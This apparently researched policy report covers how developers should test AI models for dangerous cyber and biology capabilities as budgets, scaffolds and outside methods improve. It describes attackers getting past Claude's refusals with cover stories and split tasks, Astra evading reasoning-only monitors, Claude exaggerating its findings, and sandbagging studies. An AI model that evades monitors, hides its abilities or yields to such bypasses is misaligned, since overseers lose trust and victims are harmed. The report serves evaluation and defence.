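OpenAI used large budgets for its most demanding cyber tests. To rule out the Critical level for GPT-5.5, it gave the model a lot of computing and automatic checks on its progress. Astra needed 29 hours to produce its first working attack on a hardened browser, and experts found that the browser build it had attacked lacked some of the normal protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. A one-day limit would have ended the test before either result.

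Astra is already at OpenAI's highest cyber level, so a higher reasoning setting can't raise that rating. It could still matter in biology, where OpenAI rates Astra High but not Critical. One test for the Critical level involves predicting how well variants of a virus shell package their genetic material. Astra scored 0.528 on it, against an indicative threshold of 0.600. More reasoning might close a gap like that if the score rises quickly enough with the reasoning budget.

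### When would more reasoning cross a threshold?

Suppose a model scores 50 on a test of dangerous capability at the budget its developer used. The threshold is 70, and each doubling of the budget adds 6 points. These numbers are invented, but the pattern matches AISI's finding that success on hacking tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget. At m times the tested budget, the score is

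50 + 6 × log2(m).

It reaches 70 after 20/6, or about 3.3, doublings, which is about ten times the tested budget. The developer in the opening case, which allowed ten times as much reasoning, would end up at 69.9.

More generally, the budget at which the score reaches the threshold, as a multiple of the tested budget, is

2^((threshold − tested score) / points per doubling).

The answer depends strongly on the slope, as the table shows. The last column includes a 5-point safety margin, so the developer has to stop at 65.

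| Points per doubling | Budget at which the score reaches 70 | Budget at which the score reaches 65 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 102 times | 32 times |
| 6 | 10 times | 5.7 times |
| 10 | 4 times | 2.8 times |

A developer therefore needs a good estimate of the slope, and two nearby measurements won't provide one. Suppose the model scored 38 at a quarter of the full tested budget and 50 at the full budget, a gain of 6 points per doubling. If each score could be off by 3 points, the true slope could be anywhere from 3 to 9, and the crossing could be anywhere from 4 to 200 times the tested budget. If the developer also tests at a sixty-fourth of the budget and the model scores 14, the same errors put the crossing at about 5 to 24 times the tested budget. That range is still wide, but narrow enough to show that a tenfold increase needs a new test.

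The straight line can also be wrong. If the curve flattens, the calculation triggers a test too early, which costs money but does no harm. Triggering a test too late is more serious. Agents solved some of AISI's hacking tasks only with very large budgets, and a curve measured at smaller budgets might not show that agents could solve those tasks.

A test that is too easy can't show how much a model gains from more computing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried, so its score couldn't rise at higher settings even if its ability did. On OpenAI's version with flaws from June to August 2026, Astra scored 39.0%, which leaves room to measure a gain.

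### Three possible rules

A regulator or company could require a new test for every new product tier, or only when a setting exceeds the largest reasoning budget already tested. Alternatively, it could have the developer measure the score across a range of budgets and approve those where the score stays safely below the threshold. The table applies each rule to three changes.

| Change | Retest every new tier | Retest above the largest tested budget | Approve a measured range |
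|---|---|---|---|
| A new setting between two tested ones | Retest | No retest | No retest |
| An existing setting gets a token limit above any tested budget | No retest | Retest | Retest |
| A new way of combining attempts, with the same total tokens | Retest only if sold as a new tier | No retest | Retest if the approval specifies the method |

Retesting every tier is the easiest rule to enforce, because developers list their tiers publicly. But it would direct testing to the wrong changes. A developer would have to test a harmless intermediate setting but could raise an existing setting's token limit without a test, as long as the name stayed the same. The rule would also give developers a reason to make increases this way. A new tier should instead trigger a check of whether existing test results cover it.

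A rule based on the largest tested budget avoids most of this waste. It also gives developers a reason to test with generous budgets before release, since that leaves room for later products. To apply it to a Pro product, the developer has to add up the tokens from all parallel attempts, including those used to choose among them. Read strictly, though, the rule requires a full retest even when a limit rises by only 10%, an increase that would add less than a point in the example above.

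The main weakness of a rule that limits only the number of tokens is that the same budget can produce different results. For example, recursive self-aggregation beat majority voting on competition mathematics with about the same budget. A developer could improve its method of combining attempts without exceeding the tested budget, so the rule has to limit the method as well.

Measuring a whole range takes more planning but not much more computing. If a developer tests at the full budget, half of it, a quarter and so on, all the runs together use less than twice the computing of the largest one. OpenAI already plots success rates against output tokens for ExploitGym, another test of building attacks. If the score exceeds the threshold at the top of the range, the developer can still get approval for the lower budgets. A single failed test at the largest budget would not show where the safe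 range ends.

Testing several settings can also reveal risks that are greater at low effort. OpenAI monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to carry out a hidden harmful task, the model was better at low effort at evading monitors given only its reasoning. Monitors also given its actions did much better. A developer that tested only the highest setting would have underestimated how easily reasoning-only monitors could fail.

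Approving a measured range is the best of the three rules when a model is near a threshold. The approval should cover only budgets the developer has tested, because the extrapolation above is too uncertain to justify approving others, though it is useful for deciding how far to test. The approval should end when the weights or tools change, since either can change the slope. For a model far below every threshold, the simpler rule based on the largest tested budget is probably enough.

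### Customers can exceed any tier

A customer who wants more reasoning than the highest setting offers can send the same request many times and keep the best answer. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 55.9% to 68.7%. An attacker can get similar gains on break-ins, where success is easy to recognise.

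A homemade Pro version will probably be somewhat worse than the official one. OpenAI doesn't show customers the model's full reasoning, so a customer's software has less information for choosing among answers. But it can be cheap, since Astra costs $50 per million output tokens through OpenAI's paid interface. If the developer in the example had tested with 1 million output tokens per task, a customer could buy ten times that amount for about $500 per task, plus the input. Separate attempts may add fewer points per doubling than one long line of reasoning, so the customer might need to spend more to reach the threshold. Still, refusing to sell a tenfold tier would not keep a determined attacker below the threshold.

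Product tiers still make some difference, because a Pro setting gives a novice the extra capability without any programming. It may also help more on tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a laboratory procedure. A rule based only on tiers would cover these cases but miss customers who get the extra capability by writing a short script.

The budget in a safety test should therefore reflect what an attacker could use on a whole task, across all requests. Goemans and colleagues describe a similar standard, under which developers ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. Monitoring also has to cover the whole task. OpenAI includes repeated attempts in its list of threats for Astra, and measures how well the model's refusals hold up as the number of attempts to get around them grows. Developers could likewise report how dangerous capabilities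 change with the number of attempts. If a developer approves 1 million tokens per request but doesn't limit the number of requests, it has in effect approved a much larger budget for any task whose result is easy to check.

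## What if outsiders get more from a released model?

A model can become more capable after approval even if its developer changes nothing. Suppose a developer releases a model that scored well below a capability threshold in its tests. Six months later, a university group publishes a scaffold that makes the same weights perform much better. Rules about updates don't apply, because the developer hasn't updated anything, but the test result behind the approval is out of date. Researchers use the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between the performance a test got from a model and the performance someone else can get from it.

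### Cheap gains on hacking exercises

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent with less than $36 of computing, enough for eight hours on an H100, a widely used AI chip. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model, and attempted exercises from a competition for high-school students. The simulated attacker had no help from experts or stronger models and learned only whether each attempt had succeeded.

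The researchers used 54 exercises to develop improvements and 36 others to test them. The original agent solved 58% of the test exercises with one attempt at each. The researchers then tried five ways to improve it, only one of which changes the weights.

| Method | Changes the weights? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | No | Large gain, with up to 33 attempts per exercise within the budget |
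| More rounds of action in each attempt | No | Single-attempt score stopped rising at 40 rounds |
| Rewriting the prompt after each failure | No | Largest gain, with up to 15 rewrites within the budget |
| Having the model redesign its own scaffold | No | Better on average, but results varied widely between designs |
| Training the model on its own successes | Yes | Improved after training on only 33 successful runs |

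The best score was over 81% of the exercises, more than 40% above the original score. To reach it, the model read the record of each failed attempt and wrote advice for the next one. Part of the gain comes from the extra attempts, since the original agent had only one. But rewriting the prompt also beat plain repetition, so a test that only repeated the exercises would still have underestimated the agent.

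Two of these methods, repeated attempts and prompt rewriting, need a target the attacker can reset. Someone with a copy of a program can attack it as often as they like, but a live login page may lock the account after a few failures. The experiment also used easy exercises and a 2024 model, so it shows that an elicitation gap can open cheaply but not how large it would be for a current model.

In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which covers newer models, the strongest models had an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that take a human expert about two hours when given 2.5 million tokens per task. With 50 million tokens, the estimated task length at that success rate rose to about 14 hours. The higher figure is probably an extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's suite in May 2026 took 12 hours. On a health benchmark, raising the token budget above the usual level didn't improve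 results.

Even tests with large budgets can underestimate what a model can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes its results as a conservative lower bound because the researchers used one simple scaffold and left out more elaborate search methods.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a hacking operation that used a released model. Anthropic detected the operation in September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

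The attackers had built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It split each operation into small tasks, assigned them to separate instances of Claude and tracked the results. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source security programs, and the attackers' own work went mainly into connecting them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

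The group also got past Claude's refusals by claiming to test its clients' defences and by giving Claude small tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. The campaign therefore combined a systems gain with a failure of containment. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, which limited what the attackers could do.

Anthropic published no score for the same model without the attackers' scaffold, so the case doesn't show how much the scaffold added. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, offer indirect evidence from 832 accounts Anthropic had banned. They gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score, although it used only 30 attack techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts did. They attribute the difference to the scaffold. But their score also reflects the attacker's profile and the harm done, so it can't separate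 the scaffold's effect from the group's skill and choice of targets.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals, now uses this approach, and that publicly available software reproduces much of the scaffold. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

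### Designing a trigger

Developers already promise in their frameworks to reassess models as elicitation improves, but they generally don't specify how large an outside gain must be to require reassessment, or how quickly they must respond. A regulator could set both the threshold and the deadline in advance with a re-evaluation trigger based on outside evidence.

A report should contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the result: the model version, scaffold, tools, token budget, number of attempts, tasks and logs. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, a capability claim that omits how the tester elicited the result applies only to the configuration tested. Evidence of misuse should count even without a score, because attackers don't publish benchmark results. The developer should then rebuild the attackers' system as far as it can and measure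 the gain. Reports of gains from further training should count if the weights are public or the developer offers fine-tuning.

The tasks should relate to a capability threshold, so a better score on customer-service questions shouldn't require a new hacking test. Results on public hacking exercises should be enough to start the process, but the developer should use its private tasks to decide the outcome.

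The closer a model is to the threshold, the smaller the reported gain that should trigger a repeat test. Suppose a model solves 50% of the private tasks, the threshold is 70%, and the developer keeps a safety margin of 5 points. The approval then holds up to 65%, which leaves 15 points of room. A reported gain of at least half that, or 7.5 points, could trigger a repeat test, because waiting for a report of 65% would leave no time to respond. A model measured at 62% would have only 3 points of room, less than the random variation in many tests, so its developer should already apply the stronger safeguards.

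Anyone, including competitors, should be able to report, because a repeatable result doesn't depend on the reporter's motives. Reports should go to the developer and a public body at the same time so that the developer can't hide them. Researchers also need protection, since a company that bans accounts for hacking may ban the people testing its model. Guru and colleagues describe an Anthropic programme that lets verified defenders continue security work that attackers might also do. A similar programme could cover people who report elicitation gaps.

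The developer is best placed to repeat the test because it has the private tasks and can switch off refusals, but it also has a reason to find no gain. A public body should therefore be able to observe the test and run its own if the result is disputed. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (AISI, July 2025) could be a starting point for the procedure.

The developer could have five business days to check that a report is complete and relevant, and another 20 to repeat the test. If the report suggests immediate danger, the developer should set temporary limits before doing these checks. Anthropic took ten days to map the GTG-1002 operation but banned accounts as it found them.

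The result of the repeat test would determine what happens next:

- If the gain doesn't appear, the developer records the reasons and closes the report.
- If the gain appears but the score stays at or below 65%, the approval stands. The higher score becomes the new baseline, and the developer adds the method to its standard tests.
- If the score exceeds 65%, the approval lapses for every configuration that can reach that level. The developer must restrict those configurations or strengthen its safeguards, then carry out a full assessment.

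### One report from start to finish

Suppose the university group tests the model on 100 public hacking tasks, with four attempts at each. The model succeeds in 52% of attempts with a plain loop and 1 million tokens, and in 74% with the group's scaffold and 5 million tokens. The 22-point gain exceeds the 7.5 points required, and the group sends in its code and logs.

The developer accepts the report on the fifth business day. By the 25th, it has tested both scaffolds at both budgets on its private tasks, with these invented results:

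| Scaffold | 1 million tokens | 5 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 50% | 63% |
| The group's scaffold | 53% | 67% |

The total gain is 17 points instead of 22, perhaps because the group had tuned its scaffold to the public tasks. Most of the gain comes from the larger budget, so blocking this scaffold would achieve little. But 67% is above the limit, so the approval for a budget of 5 million tokens lapses.

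The developer hosts the model on its own servers, so it can lower the token limit and apply stricter monitoring to hacking requests. The limit must apply to a whole task, not to each request. If the developer can't enforce such a limit, it needs the stronger safeguards for every customer.

The 2-point difference between 67% and 65% could easily be due to chance, but the rule should still treat the limit as exceeded and let the developer pay for more runs if it disagrees. Otherwise a developer could keep its approval by running a small, imprecise test.

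### Watching leaderboards, code and papers

Goemans and colleagues propose that developers monitor agent leaderboards, code repositories, research papers and social media for new methods, and reassess released models when someone finds a better technique. This requires few resources and could catch public scaffolds such as Poetiq's and Land's soon after release. Code repositories are especially useful to monitor now that attackers can download much of a hacking scaffold.

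Leaderboards are less reliable as a warning. Goemans and colleagues list Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, but most of their other examples test coding or general office work. A private system like the one GTG-1002 built, which Anthropic discovered through activity on its own service, also won't appear on a leaderboard, so Goemans and colleagues also recommend that developers share information about attackers.

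A developer that only monitors outsiders' methods can decide that none of them matter. A regulator could require it to keep a dated log of the methods it reviewed and its reasons for dismissing any of them. Under its public framework, OpenAI already includes external research in its risk assessments and investigates possible safety incidents that users, regulators or the press report. But a new scaffold that hasn't harmed anyone may not count as an incident, so outsiders still need a way to start a test.

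### Remedies for hosted models and released weights

A developer that hosts its model can change what every customer gets within hours. Once it publishes the weights, it can't recall the copies.

| Remedy | Hosted model | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Limit tokens or attempts | Possible, though attackers can use several accounts | Users set their own limits |
| Monitor use and block misuse | Possible for single requests and whole accounts | Depends on whoever runs the computers |
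| Require verified users | Possible | Can't affect existing copies |
| Withdraw a feature | Possible, though users may build a substitute | Users can keep or rebuild it |
| Withdraw the model | Possible | Can only stop official downloads and hosting |

Usage limits slow down attacks that need many attempts, but they also restrict legitimate customers, including security teams. Monitoring whole accounts can be more selective, and sustained activity eventually exposed the group GTG-1002. Anthropic then improved its hacking classifiers and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

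Stolen accounts weaken both monitoring and identity checks. In one case Anthropic investigated, verifying the original customer wouldn't have stopped the attackers, because they used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Withdrawing a feature works when the gain depends on something only the developer can provide. OpenAI could switch off the memory settings that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, but Anthropic couldn't withdraw the open-source tools that GTG-1002 had connected to Claude.

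After a developer releases a model's weights, the remaining controls mostly depend on other people. Goemans and colleagues discuss having cloud companies check customers' identities, look for dangerous content or flag unusual amounts of computing. They acknowledge serious problems with privacy, cost and law, and doubt that misuse would always stand out. Wei and colleagues' experiment used eight chip-hours, which almost certainly wouldn't stand out, and an attacker with suitable hardware wouldn't need a cloud company.

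A developer that receives a report about its released weights can still warn software makers, stop hosting the model and reconsider its next open release. Governments can also strengthen defences outside AI, for example by requiring companies that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. None of this undoes the release, so the developer needs a larger safety margin before publishing weights than before offering the same model as a service.

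### Objections to the trigger

Random variation could trigger many unnecessary tests. With one attempt at each of 36 tasks, a score near 58% has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 8 points, more than the 7.5-point gain in the example. With four attempts at each of 100 tasks, the standard error is at most 2.5 points for one score and 3.5 for the difference between two. A report should therefore be based on at least that many attempts. Some reported gains will still be due to luck, especially if many groups try scaffolds and only the successful ones report, but these will usually disappear in the repeat test.

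Private tasks are a good defence against scaffolds tuned to a public benchmark, if the developer replaces the tasks regularly and never gives them to the people who submit reports.

Disclosure is a more serious problem, because attackers could follow a detailed report of a dangerous method. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use their methods, but think the benefits of better risk assessment outweigh this. The trigger doesn't require publication, so a researcher could report privately and publish after the developer has acted, as security researchers often do with software flaws. If the weights have already been released, a delay gives defenders time to prepare but doesn't remove the danger.

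Computing costs for hacking tests are modest. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives an average of about $10 per run with a limit of 50 million tokens, and a maximum below $60. At that average, the 1,600 runs in the worked example would cost about $16,000. Staff time would add to this, and a popular model could attract many reports, so the developer should be allowed to test similar methods together. If the base model sets the limit and outsiders rarely find large gains, few reports will qualify and the total cost will stay low. Biology tests would be more expensive because repeating one may require experts or laboratory work, and 20 business days could be too short.

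## Can one worst-case test cover every configuration?

In worst-case elicitation, a developer tests the model once, in the strongest configuration it can build. If the model stays safely below a capability threshold there, it should also stay below it in every weaker configuration, and the developer could switch between those without retesting. A developer that instead repeated its tests for every new tool, budget and scaffold would spend most of its effort on configurations that turn out to be harmless.

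### The argument in symbols and numbers

Let f(w, c) be the score of a model with weights w in configuration c on a test of one dangerous capability, and let T be the threshold. The developer finds the strongest configuration it can, c*, and chooses a safety margin m. The argument has three steps.

1. Every configuration c that the developer wants approved satisfies f(w, c) ≤ f(w, c*).
2. The test shows that f(w, c*) + m < T.
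3. Therefore f(w, c) < T for every one of those configurations, with at least m to spare.

The margin allows for errors in the test and for stronger configurations built later. Configurations that really are weaker than c* don't need it.

Suppose the threshold is 70 and the margin is 10. The model scores 31 when it can only write text, 44 with a browser and a code runner, and 55 with the same tools, the best known scaffold and ten times the token budget. Since 55 + 10 is below 70, the developer gets approval for all three configurations and the weaker ones in between. If the developer offers three sets of tools, four token budgets and five scaffolds, one test has replaced 60. But if an outsider later builds a scaffold that raises the model's score to 72, the approval was a mistake.

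The steps follow from one another, so the conclusion holds if the premises are true. The developer must be able to rank configurations, its testers must have come close to the strongest one, the margin must cover later discoveries, and the model must not have underperformed on purpose. The argument covers only one set of weights, so a retrained model needs its own test.

### Ranking configurations

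A worst-case test saves work only if the developer can tell that a configuration is weaker than c* without testing it. The developer therefore has to judge strength from visible features, such as the number of tools or the token limit.

A single worst-case test works fairly well within one scaffold. Removing a tool or lowering the token limit usually makes a system weaker, and the exceptions tend to be small. Comparing different scaffolds by their features is much less reliable. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* concludes that a scaffold's complexity doesn't predict how effective it is. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on AI research, one scaffold's main weakness was handling parallel experiments, and adding a feature for that purpose made only a marginal difference.

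The best scaffold can also depend on the kind of work. Suppose one scaffold runs and repairs programs, and another searches and compares scientific papers. The same model gets these invented scores:

| Scaffold | Coding test | Research test |
|---|---|---|
| Runs and repairs programs | 60 | 35 |
| Searches and compares papers | 40 | 58 |

Neither scaffold is the strongest on both tests, so no single c* exists. A developer that uses the programming scaffold for both tests gets a research score of 35. Adding its margin of 10 gives 45, so it approves the model if the research threshold is 50. A user with the other scaffold gets 58 on the research test. The developer can avoid this mistake by finding a separate c* for each dangerous capability, which takes several worst-case tests instead of one.

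Even for one kind of work, the strongest configuration may be a combination of scaffolds. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the code and data of published papers and asked them to reproduce the results. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks in each of two scaffolds, CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the two differed on 12 tasks. Each scaffold therefore solved six tasks that the other failed, and together they solved 38. With a third scaffold, Claude Code, they solved all 39 between them, although the best of the three solved only 35 alone.

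Part of this gain is luck, because two runs of the same scaffold would also differ on some tasks. The user also has to recognise which answer is right. That is hard for a scientific result but easy for a break-in, so an attacker could try each scaffold in turn.

The study also shows why a developer can't carry c* over from one model to another. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks in Codex but only 51.3% in CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all of them in CORE-Agent and 92.3% in Claude Code. The difference for Opus is only three tasks and could be chance, but a developer that chose its scaffold by testing GPT-5.4 would have discarded CORE-Agent, where Opus scored highest.

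Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, looked for such effects across nine sets of agent tests. They estimated how closely two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of the same models, where 1 means full agreement. The estimates ranged from 0.15 for a set of web-browsing tasks to 0.85 for an earlier version of the paper-reproduction tasks. They also found an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more between scaffolds than between models. A scaffold can therefore change which tasks a system solves without raising its average score. The data include only two or three scaffolds per set, so the individual estimates are very uncertain. The web-browsing estimate could plausibly be anywhere from almost 0 to 0.58.

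Coding results are more favourable to the worst-case argument. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that changing the scaffold moved a model's success rate by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest gap was clearly more than chance. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports results for three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the task 32%.

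Scaffolds can differ by several points even if they account for only 0.3% of the variation. When each task counts as solved or failed, a 5-point gap between two scaffolds, with success rates of 47.5% and 52.5%, accounts for only 0.25% of the variation. One of the three models did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse in one scaffold than in the other two. A margin of 10 points would still cover differences of this size.

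Cost is a bigger complication. Vats and Golev found that some scaffolds used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others with similar success rates. Suppose one scaffold solves a hard task in 10% of attempts, and another solves it in 8% at a fortieth of the cost per attempt. For the price of one attempt with the first, an attacker can make 40 with the second, and has a 96% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. A developer that ranked the two by single attempts would choose the wrong c*, so it should compare configurations at equal cost.

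### How close testers come to the strongest configuration

No test can prove that a stronger configuration doesn't exist. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between capabilities a model exhibits and those it possesses. A model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out. When testers fail to find such a prompt, the model may lack the capability, or the testers may have missed the prompt. The same problem applies to scaffolds, and there are many more of those to search through.

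Goemans and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on non-model gains, call the absolute ceiling of a model's capability "an increasingly elusive target". They suggest that the developer test for what a particular attacker could achieve instead. In that case, c* is the strongest configuration that this attacker could build, which is easier to search for, but the result covers fewer attackers. A test that assumes a criminal with $10,000 gives little evidence of what an intelligence service could do, so an approval has to state which attackers it covers.

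Testers also need a rule for when to stop. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, recommend improving prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning on a separate set of practice tasks. Testers stop when further effort brings little improvement and they see no more spurious failures, which are caused by the set-up rather than a lack of ability. This rule is sensible for known methods, but testers can't use it to work out how much an untried method would add.

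Developers often publish too little for outsiders to judge how hard the testers searched. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared what eight companies reported about elicitation for models released in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described using extra computing power, tools and scaffolds in some of their tests. The institute's entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is "Not Mentioned".

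The three companies that reported their methods made different choices. Google DeepMind allowed 10 to 50 attempts at cyber tasks, OpenAI reported results for 12 attempts at hacking exercises, and Anthropic reported results for five attempts at long virology questions. OpenAI said it used custom training, scaffolds and prompts "where relevant", but didn't specify in its system card which tests used which method. A company that reports nothing may still have tested thoroughly, but an outsider who doesn't know c* can't tell whether a new configuration is weaker than c*.

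### A worst case that includes further training

Once a developer releases a model's weights, users can retrain them, so a limit on configurations alone would not cover everything users could do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as it could before releasing it in August 2025. In the notation above, the company looked for altered weights w′ that would make f(w′, c) as high as possible.

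They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not train such a model from scratch. They used the reinforcement learning methods that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. One round of training removed almost all refusals. Of two further versions, one specialised in biology and had a web browser, and the other specialised in hacking and had a terminal and a browser.

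OpenAI had already rated its o3 model below its High threshold, so o3 was a useful reference point. The biology version beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on the company's other biology tests. Most of its improvement came from removing refusals and from browsing. The hacking version scored below o3, and no model got through any of the simulated networks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either area.

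Wallace and colleagues also tried changes that leave the weights alone. Majority voting didn't help on a multiple-choice biology test. On hacking exercises, having the model choose the best of several possible next steps helped only slightly. Repeating whole attempts was more promising. They estimated from a fitted curve that an attacker would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. They thought that many attempts could be feasible against a private copy of a program, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

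This was a demanding test of further training but a weaker test of configurations. The scaffolds were simple loops with a browser or terminal, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that using specialised software, delegating to subagents or combining models could have raised the scores. Their hacking data included no real, previously unknown flaws. The comparison with o3 also leaves little margin in biology, because only weeks earlier OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent, which ran on another model in the o3 family, as High.

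### How large the margin should be

The margin has to cover errors in the test and later improvements. Suppose the score has a standard error of 2 points, and the developer allows for twice that, or 4 points. The developer also expects outsiders to add up to 9 points before the next full assessment. The margin is then 13 points, so with a threshold of 70, the model has to score below 57 in configuration c*. Using four times as many tasks would reduce the allowance for error from 4 points to 2, but the 9 points for later improvements would stay the same.

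Hardy and colleagues found a similar limit for rankings of models. Adding even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise a ranking's reliability by at most about 0.10 on their scale from 0 to 1, because the uncertainty from testing so few scaffolds would remain. They also found that absolute scores are much less reliable than rankings, which is a problem for a safety margin because a threshold is an absolute score.

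The allowance for later improvements is the hardest part to estimate. Goemans and colleagues think forecasts are most promising for inference gains, where researchers have begun to find regular curves. Gains from scaffolds are less predictable, and for secret data or equipment even a baseline is hard to establish. They conclude that developers can't yet base safety decisions on forecasts. Eli and Joel tried to estimate how fast gains from tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning build up over time, but reached only very rough figures.

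A developer could try to avoid the problem with a margin as large as the biggest gains measured so far. The largest gap between scaffolds in Starace's experiment was 28 points, and changing the harness on ARC-AGI-3 added 36. With a threshold of 70, a model would have to score below 42 with the first margin or below 34 with the second. Points on those tests don't translate directly into points on a test of dangerous capability, but margins of this size would hold back many harmless models.

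An expiry date allows a smaller margin. If better scaffolds add about one point a month, a 9-point margin would last about nine months. The developer could then repeat the test with the best scaffolds published since then and renew the approval. This rate is only illustrative, and progress could come in a single jump, so the developer would still need a way to reopen the approval before it expires in response to outside evidence.

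### Models that underperform on purpose

A model could also do badly on a test because it is hiding what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. If it sandbags in every configuration, testing it with the strongest scaffold won't reveal its full ability.

Greenblatt and colleagues studied how well training can recover hidden abilities. They trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They measured the models' true ability with the password, then tested how much of it further training could recover without the password.

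On tasks with long answers, such as programming, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. A multiple-choice test took a few hundred. Fine-tuning on examples with many mistakes recovered less, however many the researchers used. When they had no good examples but could recognise good answers, reinforcement learning usually worked, as long as the model's first attempts weren't too poor.

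These were small models by today's standards, and the locks were artificial. Greenblatt and colleagues also point out that this kind of fine-tuning doesn't measure what tools or scaffolds would add. It helps establish that a model isn't deliberately underperforming, but the developer still has to find c*.

Hofstätter and colleagues also used password-locked models in 2025. Later that year, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues repeated the exercise with a larger model and two opposing teams. One team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities, and the other had to work out which ones. Prompting was unreliable. Training on one correct example from the same test restored full performance in every model that was hiding something. Training on examples from other tests did not, and neither did training against refusals.

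The successful method sometimes improved honest models too, so the second team couldn't use it to tell the two kinds apart with confidence. This matters less for a worst-case test, because the developer needs the highest score it can get, and an honest model that improves with one example can also score higher than the first test indicated.

But a model that hides its abilities for reasons of its own might be harder to unlock than one that researchers locked with a password. All the sandbagging models came from the same base model, and the tests had clear right answers. The method also needs a correct example, which testers may not have for a task that no human expert can do.

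### Safety cases based on inability

The worst-case argument is one part of a safety case, a longer argument that sets out evidence that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The owner keeps the safety case up to date until the system goes out of service. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a version called an inability argument, which holds that the system poses no unacceptable risk because it couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried.

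Goemans, Buhl and colleagues worked out an inability argument for cyber attacks. It starts from a general claim and breaks it down until tests can support each part.

1. The system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, whether from known kinds of attack or from new ones.
2. Each known kind combines an attacker, a method and a target. For example, a technical person with no security training might use the system to find and exploit flaws in a power network.
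3. Hacking exercises stand in for the real attack. Tests on people at different skill levels show what score a beginner in security would get.
4. With the system's help, the untrained person stays below the beginner's score.
5. The testers drew out enough of the system's ability, and it did not sandbag.

The developer has to test the system's strongest configuration on at least the easiest routes to serious harm. If the system can't complete these, it is unlikely to complete harder ones.

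Later enhancements can undermine the fifth claim, because a new scaffold may show that the testers drew out too little of the model's capability. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues suggest monitoring the methods outsiders use and setting thresholds low enough that a moderate improvement doesn't create a danger. They acknowledge that some people will keep their improvements secret and that a state may have better training data than the testers.

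The other place is the first claim. Since nobody can test for attacks that don't exist yet, the developer monitors how people use the system and what attackers are doing. It also needs a written procedure for revising the safety case, and another for taking the system offline quickly. The second procedure can't work for released weights, and a company selling a hosted model has strong reasons not to shut it down.

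The template applies the revision procedure to new kinds of attack. A better scaffold for an ordinary kind of attack falls under the fifth claim, which includes monitoring and cautious thresholds but no stated procedure for revising the case. A developer could close this gap by using the same procedure for both new attacks and better scaffolds.

The template also treats each claim as either true or false, and Goemans, Buhl and colleagues suggest adding probabilities. Suppose a developer is 90% confident in each of the four premises of the worst-case argument. If the premises are independent, the developer can be only about 66% confident that all four are true. The model may still be safe if one is false, but the argument no longer proves it.

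### When the model exceeds the threshold

An inability argument fails once a model can do the dangerous thing. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cyber, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* describes as a preliminary assessment. OpenAI gave Astra the Critical rating in September. In the notation above, f(w, c*) is now at least T, and no choice of margin can make the sum smaller.

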